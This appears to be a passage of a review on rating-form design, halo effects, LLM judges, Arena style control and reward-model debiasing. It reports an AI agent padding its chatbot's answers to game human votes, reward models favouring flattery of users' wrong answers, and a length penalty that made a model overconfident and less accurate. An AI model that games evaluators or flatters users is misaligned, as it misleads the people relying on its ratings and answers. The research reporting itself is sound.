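The overall score always moved toward the attribute scores, although the small change for the stop-motion film could be chance. For the restaurant, it moved a little over halfway to the average of the attribute scores. For the cartoon and the university, it went past that average, so people were not simply averaging the attributes and may have cared about some more than others.

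In another experiment, 847 people watched the cartoon and rated its visual effects and animation. Half also rated the quality of the video stream, which was good, and the other half rated the story, which was poor. The first group gave the film 5.70 stars overall and the second gave it 4.95. A website could therefore raise this film's rating by three-quarters of a star if it asked about the stream instead of the story.

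Schneider and colleagues explain these results by suggesting that someone who has just rated the story has it fresh in memory and relies on it for the overall score, rather than thinking through everything else. If this is right, a longer form should distort the score less because it covers more of the experience. Five questions about the restaurant raised its overall score by 0.40 stars, while ten raised it by only 0.14, an increase that could be due to chance. But a longer form takes more effort, and fewer customers may finish it.

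These experiments show that the two kinds of form give different scores, but not which score is better. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest checking which score better predicts what people do next.

### Recording a fault only once

The marketing researchers Katie Mehr and Joseph Simmons (2024) made a similar check in the last of ten preregistered experiments, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting data. The first nine established how attribute questions change the overall score, and why.

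In the first two studies, people imagined restaurant visits and Airbnb stays. When something had gone wrong, those who also rated attributes gave an overall score about 0.3 stars higher on a five-star scale. The attribute questions made no detectable difference when everything had gone well. The effect was smaller for real experiences. It was 0.16 stars when people recalled a flawed restaurant meal or car ride, and 0.20 stars when they had just looked at four unimpressive paintings and rated attributes such as originality. Three further studies found no clear effect. One was probably too small, and in the other two most people had recalled good experiences.

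Mehr and Simmons call their explanation "avoiding negative redundancy". Suppose a diner had good food and rude service, and she wants to be both honest and kind. If the form has only one score, she has to give the restaurant a low one to be honest. If it also asks about service, she can give the service one star and be more generous overall, because she has already recorded the fault.

A rival explanation is that rating the food reminds her how good it was. If so, asking only about good attributes should raise the overall score, and asking only about bad ones should not. If people are instead avoiding counting a fault twice, asking only about bad attributes should raise the score, and asking only about good ones should not. The table shows how much the overall score for a flawed experience changed compared with a form that asked only for that score.

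| Attributes on the form | Airbnb stays (5 stars) | Restaurants (5 stars) | Flights, dentists, bookcases and shoes (10 stars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad | +0.36 and +0.24 (two experiments) | +0.30 | +0.33 |
| Only bad | +0.26 | +0.57 | +0.37 |
| Only good | −0.06 (could be chance) | +0.22 | +0.03 (could be chance) |

Asking only about the bad attributes raised the overall score every time, which reminders or averaging can't easily explain. The researchers' explanation doesn't predict the restaurant result for good attributes, but that result did not recur in the next experiment.

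A comment box had no such effect. People who wrote about a flawed Airbnb stay gave it a lower overall score than people who did not write. But more of the people who wrote abandoned the task, which may account for the difference. Mehr and Simmons speculate that a written complaint doesn't feel like a substitute for a low rating, perhaps because people expect companies to ignore comments.

In *How does the number of attribute ratings affect a product's overall rating?*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from TripAdvisor hotel reviews and an experiment. People who rated more attributes gave higher and less extreme overall ratings. The researchers conclude that separate questions discourage people from carrying their view of one attribute into the overall score.

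### Which overall score predicts better?

In the tenth experiment, 1,991 people imagined a disappointing restaurant visit and rated it out of ten. They then rated from 1 to 9 how likely they were to go to the restaurant and how likely they were to recommend it.

| | Overall score only | Overall score and attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Average overall score | 2.70 | 3.43 |
| Average intention to go or recommend | 1.71 | 1.70 |
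| Correlation between the two | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The attribute questions raised the overall score by 0.73 points, but people were no more interested in going to the restaurant. The score also predicted each person's intention to go less well, accounting for about 31% of the variation, down from 45%. Adding the same amount to every score would not have changed that percentage, so the questions must have raised some people's scores more than others'.

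This is the most direct evidence against collecting both kinds of score on one form, but the test was narrow. The restaurant was imaginary, and hardly anyone wanted to go there (the average intention was 1.7 out of 9), so the experiment shows how well the scores separate bad from very bad. It also measured intentions rather than actual visits, and those intentions reflect people's own opinions of the restaurant, which could be wrong.

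### Why did the cartoon lose stars?

Mehr and Simmons found that questions about faults raise the overall score, while Schneider and colleagues found that a question about the cartoon's poor story lowered it. Mehr and Simmons suggest that the difference depends on whether people had already noticed the fault. Diners notice a rude waiter before anyone asks about him. But the cartoon is a series of fights between stick figures, and viewers probably didn't miss a plot until they read the question, which then gave them a new reason to mark the film down.

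This explanation would reconcile the two papers, but the researchers proposed it after the fact and call for a test. A simple test would use a restaurant with two faults, one obvious and one easy to overlook, such as a small service charge on the bill. If the explanation is right, asking about the obvious fault should raise the overall score, and asking about the charge should lower it.

The distinction matters for AI because many errors in answers are easy to overlook. An annotator asked about correctness might catch a wrong date they would otherwise have accepted, and their lower overall score would then be more accurate. But people asked to look for errors don't always find them. Crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues had to mark factual errors separately, and they still missed most of those in confidently worded answers.

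### When attributes rise and fall together

Separate scores are useful only if people can judge the attributes separately. The halo effect makes this harder. For example, a buyer who loves the look of a kettle may also give it five stars for durability after owning it for a day.

A high correlation between attribute scores is often taken as proof of a halo, but good products tend to be good in several ways. A company that pays for a reliable heating element probably doesn't fit a flimsy lid. Suppose each score is the true quality of an attribute plus the rater's general impression, which is unrelated to quality. If true quality has a variance of 1, the impression has a variance of s², and the two true qualities have a correlation of ρ, then

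correlation between one rater's two scores = (ρ + s²) / (1 + s²)

If the true correlation between the element and the lid is 0.6 and there is no halo, their scores have a correlation of 0.6. If the true correlation is 0.2 but there is a halo, with impressions varying as much as quality does, the scores have a correlation of (0.2 + 1) / (1 + 1), which is also 0.6.

Adding a second rater can distinguish these cases. If one person scores the element and another scores the lid, only true quality affects both scores, so their correlation is ρ / (1 + s²), which is 0.6 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. This method fails if the same thing impresses both raters, such as a famous brand or, for an AI's answer, a confident tone.

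Scores can also agree because reviewers are lazy. In *The value of rating diversity within multidimensional rating system*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) point out that rating each aspect of a hotel takes effort, so users tend to post the same score for all of them. A row of fours therefore doesn't necessarily mean that there is a halo effect or that the hotel is uniformly good.

Experiments that change one attribute give clearer evidence. Hosking and colleagues found a halo effect this way by showing annotators off-topic answers. Mehr and Simmons describe a related 2011 finding by Gal and Rucker. Diners who had poor service gave the food a lower score when they were asked only about the food. When they were also asked about service, they could report the problem there, and the food score recovered. Extra questions can therefore make attribute scores more accurate while making the overall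 score on the same form less accurate.

### Helpfulness, correctness and coherence

Some developers already collect separate scores for AI answers. In Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset (2023), annotators score each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. HelpSteer2 (2024) uses the same five attributes, but in HelpSteer3 (2025) annotators compare two answers. Separate scores let a developer reward correctness in training and give verbosity no weight, or a negative one.

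HelpSteer defines helpfulness as the answer's overall helpfulness, so annotators give something close to an overall score alongside scores for four other attributes. Mehr and Simmons found inflated scores in this arrangement. An annotator who has already marked an answer down for a factual error might score its helpfulness more leniently.

Even a small effect could reverse a close comparison. Suppose annotators asked only for an overall score would give a dull but sound answer 3.0 and an answer with one obvious error 2.8. If also asking them about correctness raises the flawed answer's overall score by 0.3 and doesn't change the sound one's, the flawed answer wins by 3.1 to 3.0. A reward model trained only on the overall helpfulness score would then learn to rate the flawed answer higher, even though annotators had marked it down for correctness.

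Nobody appears to have run the Mehr and Simmons test on people who annotate AI answers, so this remains a prediction. People were generous even when rating bookcases and shoes, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on sparing someone's feelings, and it could occur even though annotators might feel no need to be kind to a chatbot. However, paid annotators follow detailed instructions, which could weaken the effect if they explain how much an error should count.

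A developer could easily test this by randomly assigning annotators to give either an overall score alone or an overall score plus separate attribute scores, using answers that experts had already checked and ranked. Half the flawed answers should contain obvious errors and half hidden ones, since asking for separate scores may make the overall score more accurate for one kind and less accurate for the other. The better form would be the one whose overall scores came closer to the experts' ranking.

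### Do LLM judges have a stronger halo than people?

An LLM judge can score any number of attributes without getting tired, but one impression of the text may still influence every score, which is called a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026), a preregistered audit, measured this effect in twelve models that graded student essays. Good writers tend to be good at several things, so their scores can correlate even without a halo effect. To account for this, Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicted each score from the quality of the essay, the harshness of the judge and the difficulty of the skill, and then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. If a judge scored an essay higher than predicted on both grammar and argument, this counted towards its halo.

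In the preregistered comparison, the models looked worse than trained human raters, with an average leftover correlation of 0.26 against 0.15. But the models had graded Portuguese essays on five skills, while the human raters had graded English essays on different ones. Sunkavalli therefore had eleven of the models grade two sets of the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and analysed the models' and the raters' scores together.

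| | Range across models | Median model | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of essays | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set of essays | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model showed more halo than the more halo-prone person on either set. But this comparison was not preregistered, and Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. The human raters' figures ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when he analysed them without the models and from 0.36 to 0.59 when he included the models, although the raters' scores had not changed. He also acknowledges that he might not have made the second comparison if the first had favoured the models.

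He found better evidence for one remedy, which is to score each skill in a separate request. When six of the cheaper models did this, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the halo fell for five of the six. Part of the drop may have come from chance errors, which affect all the scores in one request but differ between requests. A smaller halo also doesn't prove that the scores were closer to the truth.

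Adding up separate scores does not remove a judge's harshness either. Each Portuguese essay's total was the sum of its five skill scores, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest model's totals were on average 219 points lower than the most lenient model's for the same essays. All twelve models' totals correlated similarly with the human totals, between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation alone would not have revealed the difference.

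### Can five scores predict better than one?

Hong and Potteiger used GPT-4.1 to estimate the satisfaction of customers who had not left a rating. For each support conversation, the model scored overall satisfaction, the agent, the outcome, the product and the customer's effort. They also tested whether combining these scores matched customers' ratings better than the overall score alone. In the 284 conversations that had all five scores and a customer rating, the overall score had a correlation of 0.67 with the customer's rating, compared with 0.65 for a composite of all five.

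The scores overlapped too much to improve the prediction. Across 3,310 conversations, the overall score correlated at 0.94 with the outcome score and 0.85 with the agent score. Conversations that go well may really go well in every respect. The overlap may also come from halo, because GPT-4.1 produced all the scores for a conversation in one request, and Sunkavalli found more halo when scores were produced that way. Hong and Potteiger acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two causes. They also used a simple composite, so a formula with weights fitted to the customers' ratings might have done slightly better.

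Separate scores can help explain an overall rating even when they don't help predict it. In 4.8% of all conversations, the model gave the agent a high score and the product a low one. In one of these, a customer wrote that a product they had trusted for 20 years had made their pet very sick. The model scored the agent 5, the product 1 and overall satisfaction 4. A manager who saw only the 4 would have missed a possible safety problem.

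### What does a rubric leave out?

A rubric is a list of criteria that a person or an LLM judge scores one at a time. It extends attribute scores to dozens of specific questions, such as whether a scientific paper compares its method with suitable alternatives. A developer can calculate a total from the answers without asking for an overall score.

The total will be incomplete if people value things that aren't on the list. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much rubrics miss, using 2.8 million texts and records of which ones people had accepted, voted for or given prizes to. They trained one model to predict these choices from rubric scores and the results of automatic checks, and another that was also given the texts. They used the difference in how well the two models predicted the choices to estimate how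 much of people's preferences the criteria missed.

The criteria accounted for at least 85% of what was predictable in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, but for as little as 61% in other fields, including fiction and peer review. Spangher and colleagues searched for criteria with four methods and estimated the value of those they had not found, so a careless rubric probably doesn't explain the shortfall. They also tried to remove irrelevant features that the second model could have exploited. Even so, they don't claim to have shown that the whole shortfall comes from qualities people recognise but can't describe.

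They also found that when a preference model emphasized the written criteria more, it captured less of what the criteria had missed. A rubric is therefore safer for a proof than for a short story. If people like a proof partly for its confident tone, it may even help that the total score ignores that preference.

### In place of an overall score, or alongside it?

If a shop or developer needs attribute scores, the evidence favours collecting them instead of an overall score. An overall score on the same form changes with which attributes are listed, is too high for flawed experiences and, in the one test of its accuracy, predicted people's intentions less well. If only the overall score matters, Mehr and Simmons recommend asking for nothing else.

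Schneider and colleagues suggest calculating a summary from the attribute scores and letting readers choose the weights:

summary = Σ (weight of attribute × score for attribute)

If a kettle scores 5 for speed, 2 for safety and 5 for looks, its summary score is 4.0 with equal weights, but 3.2 for a parent who gives safety 60% of the weight and the other two 20% each. These weights are visible, whereas each rater's weights in an ordinary overall score are unstated. But none of these experiments compared a calculated summary with an overall score collected on its own, so the evidence against mixing the two is stronger than the evidence that a summary is more accurate.

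The form should also ask about common complaints that won't count toward the summary. In Gal and Rucker's study, diners who were annoyed by the service rated the food lower when they couldn't rate the service. Buyers may likewise give a kettle a lower durability score because it arrived late. A shop can ask about delivery and give that score zero weight in the summary.

Anyone who needs both an overall score and attribute scores can get them from different people. If 100 buyers are willing to rate a kettle, the shop can randomly ask 50 for an overall score and the other 50 for attribute scores. When individual ratings typically vary by one star, the noise in the overall average is 0.14 stars, up from 0.10 if all 100 gave an overall score. But the split prevents buyers from softening the overall score because they have already recorded a fault under an attribute. With enough products, the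 shop can also estimate how much each attribute matters to buyers by finding the weights that best predict one group's overall scores from the other group's attribute scores. An AI developer could split the work similarly, with experts checking correctness and users giving the overall verdict.

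## Can statistics remove an irrelevant feature after the ratings are in?

A better form can improve only future ratings. A developer who already has a million votes can't ask the voters to judge again, but can estimate how much length or formatting swayed them and subtract that effect. Arena does this on its leaderboard, researchers do it inside reward models, and economists have tried it on restaurant reviews. All of them have to decide how much of a feature's effect reflects bias and how much reflects quality.

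### How style control works

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model explains each vote by the gap in strength between two AI models. Style control adds a term for every feature on which their answers differ. With length as the only feature, the formulas are

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength A − strength B + c × length difference)

length difference = (A's tokens − B's tokens) / (A's tokens + B's tokens)

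The coefficient c measures how strongly votes follow length. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced the method on Arena in 2024, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They divided the difference in length by the two answers' total length because 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer. The result is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500.

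Suppose two models are equally strong, but A writes 700 tokens where B writes 300, a length difference of 0.4. If c is 0.5, A wins sigmoid(0.5 × 0.4), or 55%, of the votes. The ordinary method would rate A 0.2 stronger than B. Style control attributes the extra votes to length, rates both models equally strong and predicts an even split of votes when their answers are the same length.

The software has to work out c from the votes. It adjusts c and all the strengths together until the choices people made are as probable as possible. It can separate them because the length difference varies from one battle to the next, as in these invented results:

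| A's share of votes when its answer is longer by 0.4 | A's share when the answers are equally long | Estimated strength gap | Estimated c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 55% | 55% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 60% | 55% | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If A and B were the only models and A's answer were always longer by 0.4, the table would have only its first column. The top two rows would then be identical, and no calculation could distinguish them.

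### What changed on Arena

When Li and colleagues controlled for length and for the number of headings, lists and bold passages, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first.

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji and tone. A language model classified tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The table shows the main coefficients from both analyses.

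| Feature | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Very positive tone | not included | 0.029 |
| Neutral tone | not included | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | not included | −0.043 |
| Emoji | not included | −0.004 |

Length had by far the largest effect both times. With the 2024 coefficient, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal answer would win about 56% of votes. The same advantage in headings would win it less than 51%. Tone also had a small effect, and controlling for both tone and style moved Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick down and Claude 3.7 up.

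Tone appears to matter more in the raw votes than in the regression. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but they may also have been longer or come from stronger models, and the regression tries to separate those effects from tone. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that this comes from requests such as "Roast me", where the user asked for a harsh answer.

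Style control has been the default view of Arena's main leaderboard since May 2025, and Arena's *FAQ* still describes it as part of the ranking method. But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model in August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently. On SEAL Showdown, Scale AI controls for loading time as well as style.

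Arena has since used the same technique to correct for other influences. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its one-to-one chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these battles favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to, so Arena added a term for each effect. The side of the screen is unrelated to quality, so removing its effect is safe. The company effect is less clear, since a model may really be better at continuing a conversation that another model from the same company began.

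Changes at the top of a leaderboard are weak evidence about style, because small changes in the data can also reorder the top models. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, showed that removing as little as 0.02% of the votes, or ten out of 50,000, could change which model came first. They chose the most influential votes to remove, so losing ten at random would rarely matter. But an adjustment that affects every vote can easily swap two models that are nearly level.

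### What if the longer answers are better?

Longer answers may win because they contain more useful information, like the parking-fine reply that included the deadline. Suppose this is why voters prefer A's 700-token answers to B's 300-token answers in 55% of battles. If usefulness rises with length in the same way across the other battles, the votes and token counts will match those in the earlier example. Style control will again rate the two models as equal, even though A's answers are more useful in this case.

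Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They give the example of a reasoning question, where setting out the steps can make a model's answer both longer and better. They hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting to separate the two explanations.

The opposite error occurs when the formula leaves out a feature that affects votes. If A sounds more confident than B, and voters treat the confidence as worth 0.3, a formula without confidence will overstate A's strength by up to 0.3. It can also get the effect of length wrong, because

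estimated c ≈ true effect of length + effect of confidence × change in confidence per unit of length

Suppose the true effect of length is 0.5, and confidence falls by 0.5 for each unit of length because hedging takes words. The estimated effect will be about 0.5 − 0.15, or 0.35, so the correction for length will be too small. Arena's data show a similar bias. When Chen and colleagues removed length and formatting from their model, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose from 0.029 to 0.042. Presumably, part of the apparent preference for cheerfulness was a preference for the longer or more heavily formatted answers that cheerful models write.

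A single coefficient is also accurate only if a feature matters equally for every question. In the votes on search answers that Miroyan and colleagues analyzed, length mattered about half as much for simple factual questions as it did overall, so using the overall coefficient for those questions would subtract about twice as much as it should. Arena, then called LMArena, published its ranking code with an example of style control, so outsiders can test other features and separate coefficients for different kinds of question.

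### A test on ten models

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) could compare style-controlled ratings with a measure of ability that doesn't come from votes. In September and October 2026, ten AI agents each spent up to six days turning the same unfinished language model into a chatbot. The researchers tested the chatbots on 20 benchmarks and let visitors to a conference and a website compare them blind. They also included Nvidia's own finished version of the model.

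The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Without style control, the ratings of the ten agent-trained chatbots spanned 365 points, so the best should beat the worst in 89% of votes. Style control reduced the span to 208 points, which lowered that figure to 77%. It also removed the 21-point lead that Nvidia's version had held over the best agent-trained chatbot.

Style control did not move the ratings closer to the benchmark results, which it should have done if it had removed only bias. For each chatbot, Huang and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the unfinished model and Nvidia's version it had closed on 12 of the benchmarks. This progress correlated with the human ratings at 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it.

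This is a weak test. The ratings come from 795 votes, and with ten chatbots even a correlation of 0.6 could be due to chance, so a change of 0.01 is not meaningful. The figures are also rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the chatbots. Style control can shrink the gaps between their ratings without changing that order, and both the best and the worst agent-trained chatbots kept their ranks.

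The benchmarks aren't a perfect standard either. One chatbot scored 2.3% on a science test mainly because it left out the line from which the scoring program read the answer. The benchmark that correlated best with people's ratings (0.95) used an LLM judge, which may favor longer answers, as people do.

The coefficients were unstable too. Lists (0.29) and bold type (0.22) seemed to matter more than length (0.17), but the plausible range for length ran from slightly below zero to 0.37. In a second round of voting on retrained chatbots, the coefficient for length was 0.39 and bold type had no effect. If a leaderboard has few votes, it may therefore be better to use coefficients from a larger one with similar users and questions.

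Before that second round, each agent received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever". The typical answer from the chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens to 508. The chatbot's style-controlled rating rose by 172 points relative to Nvidia's version, but its benchmark progress rose by only 4 points.

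Style control is supposed to cancel the benefit of extra words, so a gain of that size needs another explanation. Many of the chatbot's original answers were probably too short to be useful, in which case the improvement was real. The formula also assumes that each step in the length difference has the same effect, and voters may punish a one-line reply more than that. Length doesn't explain every result, though. The chatbot trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points with answers of about the same length, and the one trained by GPT-6 Astra cut its typical answer from 519 tokens to 305 and stayed level with Nvidia's.

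### Removing length from the reward

A version of style control also exists for LLM judges. AlpacaEval is a benchmark on which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and its length-controlled version estimates what the result would be if both answers were equally long. Dubois and colleagues (2024) found that this raised the benchmark's correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. But Arena did not yet adjust its ranking for length, so the result shows closer agreement with voters, who may themselves have preferred longer answers.

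To change what a model learns, developers have to correct the reward, not just the leaderboard. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes several earlier attempts to do this. ODIN splits the reward into one part for quality and one for length, and discards the length part before training the language model. Crome uses edited answers to teach the reward model to distinguish real improvements from superficial changes. For example, if two versions of a reply about the parking fine differ only in their pleasantries, the reward model learns to score them equally.

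Most of these methods require knowing which features to remove. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts scores for features that a program can count, such as characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and bold type, so it won't help with a bias nobody has thought of. Crome's developers instead list the qualities that should matter, so they don't have to name every irrelevant feature. But their list must include every relevant quality, and Spangher and colleagues found that a written list misses much of what people value in fiction.

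In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) present the correction that has been tested most directly against correct answers. For school maths problems, they gave five reward models a short correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a correct answer padded to nearly three times the length. A sound reward model should prefer the correct answer equally often whether or not it is padded. An older model favoured padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, were biased against long answers and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one.

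A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers before it produces a score. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for padded answers and for short ones, and treated the difference between the averages as the direction that represents length. They then removed that direction from every answer:

corrected list = original list − (amount of length in the list × length direction)

This narrowed the gap between padded and short answers in both kinds of reward model. Fein and colleagues also had the reward models pick the best of 64 answers to new maths problems. The average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. On a general test of reward models, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers treated any loss below five points as acceptable, a generous threshold, since about five points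 separate the top five models on that test's leaderboard.

### When the correction removes something useful

The objection that a control can remove real quality also applies to reward models, and Fein and colleagues measured the loss. They added a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. A good reward model should favour high confidence on questions it can judge correctly and low confidence on the others. The table shows the correlation between this rule and the behaviour of three reward models when the researchers removed some or all of the preference for confidence.

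| Reward model | No correction | Half correction | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

The full correction doubled the correlation for one reward model and cut it by more than half for the other two. Those two models' preference for confidence evidently contained information about whether they could judge the answer, and the correction removed it. A developer would need questions with known answers to find out how strong a correction to use.

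When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models favored responses that agreed with it on 24% to 63% of the questions they could otherwise judge correctly. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce this flattery at any strength of correction without side effects, such as making the models less likely to favor responses that agreed with users who were right.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

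A correction can remove the bias it targets but move the problem elsewhere. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a newer reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

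The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and much less accurate on trivia questions. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Training without the length penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. The researchers' explanation is that hedging takes words and reward models already give it lower scores, so penalizing length adds to the pressure to drop caveats. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from having less room to work out an answer. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, but the researchers repeated it four times at each penalty level.

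Developers would probably not notice such a failure, because they usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated from such a set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in it. Training with the same corrected reward can improve one language model and push another towards a different bias, but the test results will be the same in both cases.

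One published correction cut the average correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval's questions from 0.32 to 0.04, but that figure pools answers to different questions. Among answers to the same question, all four of the newer reward models tended to give higher rewards to shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the link with length was stronger than before. Both results are possible if answers to questions that need long answers also tend to get high rewards, because this offsets the preference for short answers in the pooled figure. A developer who uses the corrected rewards to pick the best of several answers to one question will still get answers that are too short.

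Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward bias, including *One Bias After Another*. In five of them, quality fell in at least one setting. One of these five removed the length direction, which still improved results with four of the five reward models. Another 12 works reported better answers after training or selection but didn't measure enough other features to rule out a new bias. The remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of the resulting answers.

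They advise testing a corrected reward on at least two language models and measuring length, confidence and flattery in the answers. This test would have caught the overconfident Llama model, but it can't catch a shift to a feature that nobody measures, as Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge. Apart from methods such as Crome, the corrections themselves also work only on features that someone has named.

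### Adjusting restaurant averages

Review researchers use a similar calculation, but they usually adjust for the reviewer instead of the product's features. Suppose a strict reviewer gives restaurant X three stars and Y four, while a generous one gives Y five and Z four. The plain averages are 3.0 for X, 4.5 for Y and 4.0 for Z. Both reviewers went to Y, where their scores differed by one star. Adding half a star to the strict reviewer's scores and taking half a star off the generous one's gives

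| Restaurant | Plain average | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Y | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Z | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Z's full-star lead over X came entirely from who had reviewed it. As with style control, the calculation estimates both sets of numbers together. It can separate strictness from quality only if the two reviewers have a restaurant in common or a chain of other reviewers connects them.

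Dai, Jin, Lee and Luca (2018) built a fuller model for Yelp in *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings*. The model allows for differences in reviewers' accuracy as well as their strictness, the influence of earlier reviews, and changes in a restaurant's quality over time. They conclude that their adjusted average uses the information in reviews much more efficiently than a plain average.

The objection to style control applies here too. The generous reviewer may have given Y five stars because she loves its spicy food. If so, her score reflects her taste for that food, and it is a mistake to take half a star off Z, which serves something else. Accuracy is just as hard to define. A model that learns accuracy from agreement among reviewers will give less weight to someone with consistent but unusual tastes, much as a filter for inconsistent annotators can exclude people with minority opinions.

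### Which field has checked its corrections?

AI researchers have done more to compare their corrections with an outside measure of quality, largely because they can look up the answer to a maths or trivia question. Fein and colleagues and Lamparth and colleagues both used such questions, and the results changed their conclusions. Without those results, the length penalty would have looked like a success. There is much less evidence to support style control on public leaderboards. *RSI Arena* includes a comparison with benchmarks, but ten chatbots are too few to show whether the correction helped.

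In the research on reviews, Hu and colleagues checked their corrected ratings against sales, not quality. Guo and colleagues' comparison with hotel guests' private scores properly tests a correction for missing reviewers, but it can't detect an error that all the guests share, such as marking a hotel down for its price. The efficiency of the Yelp average depends on whether the model describes reviewers correctly.

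Researchers could run a stronger test on existing data by adjusting the star ratings in De Langhe and colleagues' comparison for each reviewer's strictness. If the adjustment helps, the higher-rated product should do better in the laboratory more often than the original 57% of the time.
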